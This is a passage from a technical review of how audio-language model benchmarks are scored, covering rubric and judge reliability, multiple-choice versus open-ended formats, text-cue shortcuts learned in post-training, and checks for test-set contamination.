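A rubric divides an answer into smaller judgements, which makes it easier to see what a model got wrong. In LongAudioSpan, Huang and colleagues have the judge grade content as 0, 0.5 or 1 and timing as 0 or 1. An essential criterion uses only one of the two. It uses timing if the question asks when something happens, and content otherwise. A supporting criterion with a reference time uses both. If $\sigma$ is the content grade and $\tau$ is the timing grade, its score is

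$$s = \begin{cases} (\sigma + \tau)/2 & \text{if } \sigma > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \sigma = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the answer gives no time, the score is just $\sigma$.

In an invented example, a model is given a recording of a town meeting and asked why the chair stops the vote. It answers, "The clerk counted some ballots twice. She admits it at 14:31, and a man in the audience shouts at 22:40."

| Criterion | Weight | Content | Timing | Score |
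|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: the clerk counted some ballots twice | 1 | 1 | not graded | 1 |
| Supporting: the clerk admits the mistake (14:20–14:35) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Supporting: a man in the audience shouts (15:02–15:10) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The weighted mean is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2, or 0.875. If the man had not shouted, the last criterion would score 0 regardless of the time the model gave.

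If the model had left out the second timestamp, it would have scored a perfect 1. A timestamp can raise a criterion's score only when the content is partly correct, and a wrong one halves the score when the content is fully correct. Huang and colleagues instruct models to cite times but don't penalise omissions, so a model could gain points by ignoring the instruction. Most models don't seem to do this yet. Across four of the closed models, only 10% to 13% of required times were missing, while the share that were wrong rose from 46% on the shortest recordings to 67% on the longest.

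The timing rule has another loophole. A single timestamp must be within five seconds of the reference, but a time span counts as correct if it overlaps the reference at all. If the rule is taken literally, "between 0:00 and 50:00" would be correct for anything in a 50-minute recording. Limiting the span's length would fix this, and a small penalty for omitting a time would remove the incentive to leave it out.

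Even with these faults, grading content and timing separately can show a difference that a single overall mark would hide. On recordings longer than half an hour, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned over 54% for content, but fewer than 10% of the times it gave were right.

### Checking the judge against people

Like Krippendorff's alpha, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

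Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. If the judge and the human graders each accept half of the criteria, $p_e$ is 0.5, so a judge that agrees with people on 90% of criteria has a kappa of 0.8.

Gosai and colleagues tested six judges on the 1,712 criteria in Audio MultiChallenge. Contributors had written each criterion as a yes-or-no statement about the model's final reply.

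| Judge | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| o4 Mini | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.811 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.765 |

These high values suggest that narrow yes-or-no criteria are easier to judge than overall quality. However, a conversation passes only if the reply meets every criterion, and each conversation has 3.8 criteria on average, so errors accumulate. If the judge agrees with people on 93% to 94% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will match them on every criterion in only about 78% of conversations. Many of the mismatches won't change the result, because the reply also fails another criterion, but the pass rate is still less certain than the kappa suggests. The human graders also saw only replies from GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and weaker models may produce stranger replies that are harder to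 judge.

A judge's instructions need testing too. Nesterenko and colleagues compared seven set-ups on 93 answers that people had graded. Gemma 4 12B matched the human grades on 89 answers and Qwen3-8B on 88, and the researchers chose Qwen because it was faster. When they then told a judge not to reward long answers, agreement fell from 92% to 89%. They report that the judge began to treat length as a sign of correctness instead of checking the facts.

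The fall is about three answers, which could easily be chance. It shows only that a sensible-sounding instruction may not help, not that such warnings usually do harm. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step through a rubric didn't help either. Agreement was 88%, and each verdict took 15.8 seconds instead of 1.1.

With 93 answers, a measured agreement of 95% has a 95% margin of error of between 4 and 5 points, so a sample this small is enough to rule out a poor judge but not to tell which of two good ones is better. The sample should also resemble the answers the judge will grade later. Nesterenko and colleagues checked their judge on questions that require inference from synthetic speech, then used it on questions whose answers are stated outright in human speech.

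Human graders need clear instructions as well. In the guidelines that Sedláček and colleagues used, a rating of 1 covers answers that are "irrelevant or too long". But under a later tip, graders should deduct at most one point for length and give a largely correct answer at least a 3. A long, correct answer could therefore get a 1 from a grader who relied on the scale and a 4 from one who followed the tip. Instructions like these may cause some of the apparent disagreement about audio.

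### Judges that hear the audio

A judge given the recording would not have to rely on a written description, which often leaves out what a grader needs. In the review of MMAU and MMAR by Sedláček and colleagues, graders marked the description as insufficient for 31% of questions (571 of 1,872). Better prompts and a new grading interface reduced this to 4% for MMAU-Pro, so poor descriptions caused much of the problem, rather than the limits of text.

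The judge's access to audio matters more when models reply in speech. In Audio MultiChallenge, the judge reads only the text that accompanies the spoken reply, so it can't detect whether a model whispered when it was supposed to. Gosai and colleagues call this a key limitation and suggest exploring judges that process audio directly.

Sedláček and colleagues avoid audio judges because using one audio model to assess another is circular. The problem is worst for the hardest questions. In LongAudioSpan, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered only 38% of the questions about the number and position of edits. It would have little basis for correcting another model's answers to those questions unless it relied on the answer key. Processing time is another concern, since an audio judge has to process the whole file, while a text judge takes the same time for a two-hour recording as for a ten-second clip.

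A judge can also make little use of the audio it receives. Audio-language models answer many benchmark questions well without the clip, and a judge needs the clip even less when its prompt includes the reference answer. High agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out, because a judge that only compares the answer with the reference will agree with them most of the time.

Designers can test whether a judge model uses the audio by giving it a deliberately wrong reference answer. Suppose a clip has four knocks, the reference answer is three, and the model being tested answers four. A judge that uses the audio should accept the answer or flag the conflict, while one that ignores the audio will reject it. Repeating the test with silence in place of the clips would show how many of the judge's corrections depend on the audio. People should listen to the clips first to confirm that the sound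 is clear enough to determine the right answer.

Until an audio judge passes such a test, a text judge with a checked description is the safer default for written answers. Human listeners are the best standard for how a spoken reply sounds, and designers can have them rate a sample to check automatic measures such as loudness or speaking rate.

### How judges go wrong

A judge usually cannot credit a correct answer that the reference omits. Nesterenko and colleagues examined disagreements between their judge and people, and found a reference that listed only one of two properties named in the recording. The judge marked answers that gave both as wrong. LongAudioSpan has a similar risk because a language model derived its criteria from written captions, so a model gets no credit for supporting its answer with a real sound that the caption omits. Designers can look for these cases by collecting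 answers that several strong models agree on but the judge rejects, then having someone listen to the clips.

**Errors in the description.** Sedláček and colleagues found that Gemini, which had seen the reference answers, sometimes based its explanations on the text instead of the audio. Such an explanation gives the judge no evidence independent of the reference. AIR-Bench's labels are less prone to this problem because they existed before the questions, although they can still be incomplete. One precaution is to have the model describe the audio without seeing the reference, then check whether its description supports the answer.

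Scoring answers against a list of criteria can favour long answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. Gosai and colleagues included criteria that penalise unwanted content, such as mentioning a product the user had ruled out, but models with longer replies on average still met a larger share of the criteria, and the relationship was almost linear. After reviewing Gemini's replies, they concluded that its high scores came mainly from better understanding. They may be right, since better models may also write more, but comparing different models can't separate the effect of length from that of understanding. A cleaner test would add true but irrelevant sentences to a fixed set of answers and rescore them, so that any rise in score would be due to length.

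**Favour for the judge's own family.** Gosai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models favour their own outputs, so they didn't let the models under test act as judges. But o4 Mini comes from OpenAI, like three of the tested models, so this doesn't rule out favour for related models. Other benchmarks have closer ties:

- In AIR-Bench, GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, judged the results and formed half of the pipeline that scored highest on speech, with 7.54 compared with 7.04 for the best audio-language model. Those questions depend mostly on the words, so the pipeline may have deserved its lead.
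- In LongAudioSpan, GPT-5.4 judged its own answers from captions. They scored 56.5%, just ahead of the best audio model's 54.6%.
- In MMAU-Pro, a Qwen model judged other Qwen models. GPT-4o Audio beat Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on speech, sound and music questions but trailed it by 43.2% to 47.6% on open-ended ones. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.5%, 15 points above the best Qwen model, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to put Qwen first.

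None of these results proves that a judge favours its own model family. To measure favouritism, designers can have people grade a sample of answers from several model families, then calculate how far the judge's marks exceed the human marks for its own family and for the others. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the size of the favouritism. Using a second judge from an unrelated company is a cheaper but weaker check.

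A model's score can change with the judge. If people and both judges each mark half of the criteria in Audio MultiChallenge as met, the kappas imply that o4 Mini disagrees with people on about 6% of criteria and DeepSeek V3.1 on about 12%. The two judges must then disagree on at least 5% of criteria, or some 90 verdicts, and probably more. If one judge is stricter, replacing it with the other would raise or lower every model's score without any change in the models.

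Companies withdraw and update their models, so a benchmark that uses a commercial model as its judge will probably have to replace that judge. Yang and colleagues specify the version of GPT-4 they used and warn that others may need a substitute. Designers can prepare by saving every model's answers and keeping a set of human-graded answers. When the judge changes, they can check the new one against the human grades and rescore all the saved answers, so that old and new models are scored on the same scale.

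## Choosing between multiple-choice and open-ended scoring

A model can pick the right answer from a list but fail to give it without the list, and the reverse also happens. Several studies have used the same questions in both formats, so designers can see how much the format affects the results.

### The same questions with and without options

Huang and colleagues posed all 1,080 of LongAudioSpan's ordinary questions in both formats. For five closed models, they compared the multiple-choice result on each question with the rubric score of the open-ended answer.

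| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Rubric score where the choice was right | Rubric score where the choice was wrong | Mean rubric score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.5% | 56.0 | 35.8 | 50.8 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 54.9 | 34.4 | 49.3 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1% | 46.7 | 32.9 | 42.3 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.2% | 59.9 | 43.7 | 54.4 | 0.62 |
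| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.0% | 51.1 | 25.1 | 41.2 | 0.71 |
| All five | 68.6% | 53.8 | 34.1 | 47.6 | 0.65 |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the multiple-choice result predicts the rubric score. Suppose we pick at random one question that a model got right in multiple choice and one that it got wrong. If their rubric scores are $r^+$ and $r^-$, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r^+ = r^-)$$

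An AUC of 0.5 means that the multiple-choice result doesn't help predict which of two questions has the higher rubric score, and 1 means that every question the model got right has a higher rubric score than every question it got wrong. For example, suppose a model's rubric scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 on three questions it got right, and 0.5 and 0 on two it got wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the question it got right scores higher in three, ties in two and scores lower in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3 + 1) / 6, or 0.67.

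Huang and colleagues conclude from the AUC of 0.65 that multiple-choice success is a weak proxy for grounded comprehension. Lucky choices partly explain the low AUC. GPT-5.4 answered 40.9% of these questions correctly from the text alone. If the five models did equally well on questions they couldn't answer by listening, nearly a third of their correct choices would be lucky. The AUC would then be only about 0.84, even if the rubric separated the other questions perfectly. Much of the remaining shortfall is probably because the rubrics require more than the options do, including supporting details and accurate times. A rubric score of 53.8 on correctly chosen answers therefore doesn't mean that the models misunderstood half of them.

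The clearest cases are answers that meet almost all of the rubric or almost none of it. Huang and colleagues counted a rubric score of 0.8 or more as a pass and 0.2 or less as a fail, and excluded the 39% of answers in between.

| | Open-ended answer passed | Open-ended answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right option | 21% | 19% |
| Chose a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

When the open-ended answer failed, the models chose the right option 56% of the time (19 out of 34), a higher rate than GPT-5.4 achieved without the audio. When the open-ended answer passed, they chose a wrong option 22% of the time (6 out of 27). Multiple choice therefore overstates what models can do on some questions and understates it on others.

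One question asks when the first customer testimonial begins. All five models picked the right time, 08:12, over 06:42, 08:24 and 09:10. Without the options, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. 08:12 isn't the nearest option to any of these answers, so the models weren't picking the option closest to their own estimate. Huang and colleagues think the options let a model confirm a time it can't produce. This is plausible, though testing the models without audio would help rule out a cue in the options.

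On one question that asks for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but none chose it from the options. Four picked a more dramatic distractor. When several good models prefer the same distractor, designers should check that it is wrong.

The format can also change the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash came fourth of the five models in multiple choice but first when its open-ended answers were scored with a rubric. In SEABED, Rajgarhia and colleagues found the same order of six models in both formats and concluded that their comparisons don't depend on the format. But those models were much further apart, with multiple-choice averages from about 17% to 55%. The two formats should agree when models differ widely, but ranking models with similar scores requires both.

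### Gains that mostly disappear without options

The format also affects whether training seems to have improved a model. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied post-training, the additional training developers use to improve a model's answers. They trained Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on multiple-choice questions about speech, sound and music, using four methods. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above their average. Here, an answer scored a point if it matched the correct option.

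They then tested the models on MMAU's test-mini and on MMAR, both with the real audio and with silence in its place. They also ran both tests without the answer options, using Qwen3.6-27B to judge whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows each model's gain on MMAU, in points, over its score before post-training. Other developers trained the last three models.

| Model | Options, audio | Options, silence | No options, audio | No options, silence |
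|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio with GRPO | +14.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained directly on the right options | +10.7 | +8.4 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with GRPO | +8.0 | +6.7 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| R1-AQA | +23.4 | +17.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Audio-Reasoner | +20.5 | +18.4 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| AudioMCQ | +5.0 | +6.4 | +0.1 | +1.6 |

GRPO raised Qwen2-Audio's score on the ordinary multiple-choice test from 45.2% to 60.0%. Most of that gain also appeared when silence replaced the audio, but little of it remained when the answer options were removed. The pattern was similar on MMAR, where the score rose by 7.2 points with the options, 4.9 with silence in place of the audio, and 1.7 without the options.

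When Chen and colleagues replaced all the training audio with silence, GRPO still added 7.6 points on the real MMAU recordings, about half the usual gain. In a separate experiment, they removed the options from the training questions to test whether the models did badly on open-ended questions only because they had trained on multiple-choice ones. Qwen2-Audio still improved by only 2.0 points on open-ended MMAU, about the same as before.

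GRPO training raised Qwen2-Audio's score on MMAU partly by teaching it to follow the answer format. Before training, 17.2% of its answers matched none of the options, and afterwards 7.6% did. Among the answers that matched an option, accuracy rose from 55% to 65%, so better formatting accounts for only about a third of the gain.

One MMAU question plays ten seconds of whistling and offers four nursery rhymes as options. Before GRPO training, Qwen2-Audio chose "London Bridge Is Falling Down". Afterward, it chose the correct answer, "Mary Had a Little Lamb", but it chose the same answer when silence replaced the whistling. Without the options, it answered "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Chen and colleagues tried six wordings of the open-ended question. With or without the whistling, the trained model answered "Twinkle, Twinkle" to the four that mentioned a nursery rhyme or children's song,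 but not to the other two. The tune apparently had no effect on its answer, yet ordinary multiple-choice scoring counts this question as an improvement.

### Whether the models learned to listen

Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly taught the models to use cues in the text, and that audio-dependent gains are marginal. Their results are strong evidence that a higher multiple-choice score doesn't by itself show better listening, but weaker evidence that the models learned almost nothing about listening.

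The gain under silence can't be subtracted from the gain with audio, because the two may come from different questions. Chen and colleagues also followed 122 MMAU questions that Qwen2-Audio got wrong before GRPO and right afterwards, excluding any that the original model answered correctly under silence or without options. With silence, the trained model got 69 of the 122 wrong, so the audio seems to have mattered for more than half of them, though some of these could be guesses that changed by chance. The trained model also got 62 of the 69 wrong without options, and Chen and colleagues treat the audio in these cases as a secondary cue for choosing between options. But a model that picks "oboe" over "clarinet" because of the sound is using the audio, even if it couldn't have named the oboe without the options.

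The open-ended test may also be too insensitive to show much improvement. Before post-training, Qwen2-Audio scored 27.1% without options and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 31.1%, a gap of 4 points. With options, the gap was 26 points. GRPO's gain was smaller by the same proportion, at 2.3 points without options and 14.8 with them. The open-ended test may shrink every difference between models, or these two models may use the audio about equally well. The second explanation would fit the results of Foo and colleagues, who found that access to the audio added about 26 points to each model's MMAU score.

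A score of 27% leaves less room for improvement than it seems to if many questions have no clear answer without their options. When Sedláček and colleagues removed the options from 384 MMAU-Pro questions, graders marked 46 as unclear and another 46 as needing the options, together 24% of the total. For example, "Identify the dominant sound" may have several good answers without its options, even if only one of the four options is good.

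Chen and colleagues used MMAU and MMAR, so the 24% doesn't apply directly to their test. They changed 172 questions in MMAU and 407 in MMAR, but only to remove references to the missing options. They found only six questions that still assumed a list. Sedláček and colleagues read the questions for meaning and corrected the wording of 268 in MMAU and 134 in MMAR. Removing references to options can't fix a question that is too vague, so some of Chen and colleagues' questions probably remained hard to answer for reasons unrelated to listening.

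The judge is even stricter. It is instructed to accept an answer more specific than the reference but reject a broader one, such as "an instrument" for "bass guitar". This rule is reasonable for an exam, but it hides partial progress. A model that first answers "drums" for the bass guitar and later answers "some kind of guitar" scores zero both times. The reward in the open-ended training was similarly strict, because it required the exact words of the reference somewhere in the answer. "A quiet room indoors" would have received no reward if the reference was "quiet indoor room".

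A little listening ability does seem to have carried over. Open-ended scores with audio rose in all 16 combinations of two models, four training methods and two benchmarks. On MMAU, the average gain was 1.4 points with audio and 0.1 with silence. The 16 results are far from independent, because they share the same questions and starting models. Each gain is also small compared with the margin of error, which is 2 to 3 points on 1,000 questions.

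Skills learned through multiple choice can carry over to free answers, at least with images. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) trained a small vision-language model to match abstract squiggles in a multiple-choice task, then asked it to describe the differences between two pictures of simple shapes. A judge's average mark rose from 4.5 to 5.1, and the share of answers marked 8 to 10 rose from 25% to 33%. So training on multiple-choice questions doesn't inevitably lead to the small open-ended gains seen in audio. To tell whether those small gains come from poor learning or a poor test, researchers could use only questions that listeners can answer without options, give partial credit, and first confirm that models known to differ in hearing get different scores on the test.

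### Open-ended questions and text priors

Removing the options takes away one source of clues, but the question can still suggest an answer. Foo and colleagues ran eight models on MMAU-Pro's 625 open-ended questions. The models averaged 66.0% with the full audio, 65.6% with half of each clip and 67.9% with no audio at all. Scores on these questions therefore barely measure listening.

Text priors may be only part of the explanation. The judge's overall score also counts relevance and clarity, so a fluent answer about the wrong sound can still reach the middle of the scale. A model given no audio could score well through plausible guesses, lenient scoring, or both. Reporting correctness separately, with and without audio, would show which matters more.

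Designers should also test models on open-ended questions without the audio, as they would with multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions are hard to answer by random guessing, but a model may still not need the audio to answer them. For example, the question "Why is the crowd cheering at the end of the match?" already contains most of a good answer.

### Revealing the options late

Designers can also withhold the options until the model has to answer. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested this in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* on six video benchmarks, using three agents that search a video over several steps. The agents finished searching and answered without options, then saw the options and chose one, but could not search again.

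Across the 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, scores with late options averaged only 1.1 points below ordinary multiple choice, and were never more than 3.4 points below. The options therefore seem to have helped the agents mainly when they answered, and to have had little effect on how useful their findings were. Open-ended scores were much lower. On the long-video benchmark LVBench, one agent scored 82.3% with the options from the start and 79.2% with late options, but 58.7% or 53.3%, depending on the judge, when it answered in its own words.

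Withholding the options until after the agent has searched doesn't prevent guessing, since the agent can still choose the most likely answer from the wording. But it lets designers reuse existing multiple-choice questions without the options directing the search. An audio benchmark could have a model listen and write down what it heard, then choose from the options using only those notes. If the model kept access to the recording, it could listen again with the options in mind.

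### Comparing the formats

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but hard to write well, because each one needs several plausible distractors. Open-ended questions need no distractors, but they require work on the references, the rubrics and the checks on the judge. The judge can use little compute per answer. The one that Chen and colleagues used gave 132,000 verdicts, each a single word. Human checks take more work, and Sedláček and colleagues collected 9,663 usable ratings to train and test their grader.

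A multiple-choice score is easy to reproduce from saved answers, but López and colleagues showed that it can shift when designers reorder or reword the options. Open-ended scores depend on the judge. When Piercy and colleagues graded the same video answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, accuracy differed by up to 12 points. Repeating the scoring with the same judge usually changed the result by less than a tenth of a point. Open-ended scores can therefore be consistent if everyone uses the same judge and instructions, but scores from different judges aren't comparable.

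Guessing is easier to account for in multiple choice because the chance level is known. Blind guesses are much less likely to succeed on open-ended questions, but it is harder to estimate what a model would score without hearing the audio.

Open-ended questions are closer to how people use most audio models, since users rarely supply a list of possible answers. They also show what a model mentions without prompting, which matters for a captioning system that should report a siren nobody asked about. But some real tasks have fixed options, such as monitoring a factory by sorting machine sounds into five known faults.

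Neither format alone shows much about why a model made an error. For each background-sound clip in SCENEBench, Iyer and colleagues first asked the model to describe the audio freely, then to name the background sound if it had left it out, and finally to choose from four options. A model that fails only the first step either missed the sound at first or detected it but left it out. One that succeeds only at the last step may recognise the sound without being able to name it, or may have guessed.

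Comparing formats can also distinguish weaknesses that multiple-choice scoring hides from those that appear in both formats. In LongAudioSpan, open-ended scores on questions about when something happens were only 53% of the multiple-choice scores, so the answer options had been hiding a weakness in timing. Scores on counting questions were low in both formats.

### Short fixed answers

Many audio questions have a brief answer that designers can specify in advance, such as a number, a time, a spoken word or an instrument. A model can write this answer itself, and a program can compare it with a list of accepted versions, so the benchmark needs no answer options or judge. Iyer and colleagues scored the free answers about background sounds this way, using a list of synonyms for each sound and rejecting phrases such as "no siren" and "unsure".

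The method works only if the list of accepted answers is reasonably complete, so designers should collect answers from several people and models before finalizing it. They should also state how much error is allowed when the answer is a time. When the answer is a number, they should check how well a model could score by guessing, because one that always answers "two" may do well on questions about how many people are speaking.

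Removing the options seems to have little effect on scores when the possible answers are few and familiar. On SEABED's emotion questions, which draw on ten emotions, the six models averaged 33.1% with options and 34.4% without. On questions about what someone said in a Thai dialect, their average fell from 51.2% with options to 33.0% without. Rajgarhia and colleagues used a judge to score the answers given without options, but a synonym list would probably work for most of the emotions.

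### Choosing a format by purpose

| Purpose | Suggested format | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing many models cheaply | Multiple choice | Score without audio; order and wording of the options |
| Testing counts, times, words or named sounds | Short fixed answers | Accepted synonyms, tolerances and common guesses |
| Testing explanations, summaries or advice | Open-ended answers with a rubric | Agreement between the judge and people; score without audio |
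| Showing that a new model or training method improves listening | Both formats on a shared subset | Both formats again with silence |
| Finding out why a model misses a sound | Free description, then a direct question, then options | Whether later steps reveal the answer to earlier ones |
| Testing a system that searches long recordings, using existing multiple-choice questions | Options revealed after the search | Whether it can search or listen again |

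A sensible default for a general audio benchmark is to use short fixed answers wherever they fit, multiple choice for most other questions, and both formats on a shared subset. Rubrics are worth the effort when designers want to measure the quality of longer answers.

The shared subset should include only questions that make sense without options. Designers can test this by having several people listen and answer before they see the options or the reference. About 400 questions give a margin of error of roughly 5 points in each format, but comparing models with similar scores requires more. The questions should come from every major category, because the effect of removing options varies so much from one category to another.

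Each model then answers the subset four times, once for each combination of format (with or without options) and audio (real or silent). Designers should publish the four scores and the share of questions answered correctly in both formats, in only one, and in neither. For questions that a model gets right in only one format, a person should read a sample of the answers and listen to the clips, since the cause may be the model, the judge or the question.

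## Finding and preventing contamination

A silence control can miss contamination. A model trained on a clip and its label may need the clip as input to reproduce the label, so its score drops when silence replaces the audio, just as it would if the model had not been trained on the clip. Designers therefore need separate checks, either for test material in the training data or for signs of it in a model's answers.

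### Five routes into the training data

| What enters training | What the model could learn | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| The test clip alone | How this recording sounds, but not the answer | Yes, usually mild |
| The clip with its label or caption | The answer to questions about what the clip contains | Yes, if the label helps to answer the question |
| The transcript, as text | The words, without the voice or other sounds | Yes, for transcription and questions about what someone said |
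| The full question with its answer | The answer itself | Yes, the most serious kind |
| New questions about other clips from the same corpus, in the same style | Typical sounds, wording and answers | No, this is ordinary similarity |

If the new questions in the last row are about the test clips, they belong with the clips and captions, because the model was trained on the same recordings.

The difference between leakage and similarity can be measured in principle. Let $A_{\text{test}}$ be a model's accuracy on the benchmark, $A_{\text{fresh}}$ its accuracy on new items made in the same way from unseen clips in the same corpus, and $A_{\text{other}}$ its accuracy on equally hard items from an unrelated source. Then

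$$\text{leakage} = A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{fresh}} \qquad\qquad \text{familiarity} = A_{\text{fresh}} - A_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80%, 74% and 70% on the three sets. Leakage accounts for the 6-point drop from the first set to the second, and familiarity with the corpus accounts for the 4-point drop from the second to the third. Familiarity is harmless if the benchmark is meant to measure performance only on that kind of recording, but a claim about general audio understanding should be based on the 70%. A text prior raises all three scores, but if it is equally strong in each set, it doesn't change the differences between them.

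Altered copies of test items also count as leakage. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on masked or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same domain. Adding background noise to a test clip therefore does not make it safe to train on.

### The same few corpora

Many audio benchmarks reuse recordings that developers also use for training. In their survey of evaluation methods, Yang and colleagues counted how many of the benchmarks they discuss draw on common corpora. Their list has 31 benchmarks.

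| Corpus | Content | Benchmarks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | Sounds from YouTube videos | 8 |
| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers | 8 |
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 7 |
| AudioCaps | Captioned sounds | 6 |
| Clotho | Captioned sounds | 5 |
| MusicCaps | Captioned music | 4 |

These counts understate the overlap because some corpora share recordings. AudioCaps and MusicCaps consist of AudioSet clips with new captions, so between 8 and 18 of the 31 benchmarks contain AudioSet recordings, depending on how many use more than one of these three corpora.

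Reuse creates a risk of contamination but doesn't prove it. Some corpora, such as LibriSpeech, have an official test portion that careful developers leave out of training, but others offer less protection. The training data for EvA, an audio-language model described below, includes all 2,000 clips from ESC-50, and SCENEBench uses the same clips as its background sounds. A model trained on EvA's data would therefore already have been trained on all of those sounds, although not with speech over them.

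### An audit of MMAU

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvA*, checked three benchmarks for recordings that also appear in their own training data. They built EvA by adding a second audio encoder to Kimi-Audio and training it on questions and captions, many of them about clips from AudioSet-Strong, the part of AudioSet with labelled start and end times. MMAU also contains AudioSet clips, so some overlap was likely. The audit had four steps:

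1. They converted all 79,555 AudioSet-Strong training clips into embeddings with CLAP, a model that places similar sounds and descriptions close together.
2. They did the same for each clip in MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and MMSU, and found its nearest training clip by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.
3. They sorted the pairs into bands by similarity and listened to pairs from each band.
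4. Below 0.80 they found no consistent duplication, while the real duplicates in MMAU were at 0.80 or above. They therefore removed every MMAU item whose nearest match reached 0.80.

Xie and colleagues removed 149 of the 1,000 MMAU items, 51 on perception and 98 on reasoning. They removed nothing from MMAR and MMSU, because the similar pairs there were different recordings of similar sounds. Some of the 149 MMAU items may also be false matches, because the threshold favours catching duplicates over keeping unique clips, so the share of duplicated clips in MMAU is probably below 14.9%.

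All seven models scored lower on the remaining items, by 0.8 to 3.7 points on perception and 2.4 to 3.2 points on reasoning. The table combines the two groups, and its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | All 1,000 items | 851 items kept | Change in points | 149 items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.0% | 72.3% | −2.7 | 91% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 71.3% | 67.9% | −3.4 | 91% |
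| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 71.0% | 68.9% | −2.1 | 83% |
| EvA | 70.9% | 68.5% | −2.4 | 85% |
| R1-AQA | 68.5% | 65.8% | −2.7 | 84% |
| Audio-Reasoner | 66.0% | 64.0% | −2.0 | 77% |
| Kimi-Audio | 63.9% | 61.7% | −2.2 | 77% |

Xie and colleagues don't compare these drops with the effect of removing 149 items at random. For a model that scores about 70%, random removal would usually change the score by at most 1.2 points, so the removed items were easier for all seven models. AudioSet is so widely used that every model may have trained on these clips. But clips that closely match something in AudioSet may also be easier for any model because they are clear, typical examples of common sounds.

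EvA started from Kimi-Audio and was trained further on data that included the AudioSet-Strong clips, so comparing the two models gives a better idea of what the overlapping clips contributed. EvA leads Kimi-Audio by 8 points on the removed items and 7 on the rest. Training on the duplicated clips seems to have given EvA little special advantage, which supports Xie and colleagues' conclusion. However, the comparison is imprecise with 149 items, and Kimi-Audio may already have trained on the same clips.

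Removing the items also changed the models' ranking. Step-Audio-2-mini fell from second to fourth, but the models that overtook it had been within half a point of it.

An audit against one training set can't show that a benchmark is uncontaminated. This one covered AudioSet-Strong but not the rest of EvA's training data, which includes 20,000 Common Voice items and about 365,000 questions on music from the MagnaTagATune collection. It also didn't cover whatever Kimi-Audio and the other models had trained on earlier. Finding no duplicates in MMSU is especially weak evidence, since all its questions are about spoken language and AudioSet-Strong is mainly a collection of sound events. The method also compares only audio, so it would miss a leaked transcript or question.

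### Leaked text

A benchmark's text is easier to search for than its audio, and it can be in training data even if no model was trained on the recordings. LibriSpeech's books are in the public domain, and many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia, so both are likely to be in the text used to train language models. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found a substantial amount of both test sets in public training corpora for language models. A later paper on Swiss German, discussed below, cites their figure for LibriSpeech as two thirds of the test sentences.

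Tseng and colleagues then compared language models trained with and without the leaked sentences. The contaminated model was more likely to generate those sentences. When they built speech recognisers from the models, the contaminated one gave significantly higher probabilities to the leaked transcripts, but the difference in error rates was subtle. Leaked transcripts should affect error rates more when the speech is hard to make out, because the recogniser then relies more on which words are likely.

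Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, measured how leaked text affects results on spoken questions. They trained speech-language models on web audio and two synthetic speech sets made from web documents: Krist (readings from knowledge-rich pages) and Quest (questions and answers). They then searched the source text for any run of 6 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in a test question or its answer.

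The search flagged 4 of 1,000 questions in Spoken-Web-Questions, 25 of 1,000 in Spoken-TriviaQA and 23 of 300 in Spoken-LLaMA-Questions. Many of these were false alarms. One question about the government of Germany "in the 1920s and early 1930s" matched a biography of an American racing pilot because both contained that phrase. Requiring longer matches would reduce such errors but miss more real leaks.

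Udandarao and colleagues removed the flagged questions and compared the new score with the scores they got by removing the same number of questions at random, 100 times. They did this for four training mixtures on each of the three tests. Only one of the 12 comparisons was significant at the 1% level, a fall of 2.3 points on Spoken-LLaMA-Questions. They concluded that contamination had no major effect.

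The results on that test still suggest a small one. These figures follow from the published scores:

| Training data | Flagged questions answered correctly | Accuracy on the other 277 |
|---|---|---|
| Web audio and Krist | 16 of 23 (70%) | 50.5% |
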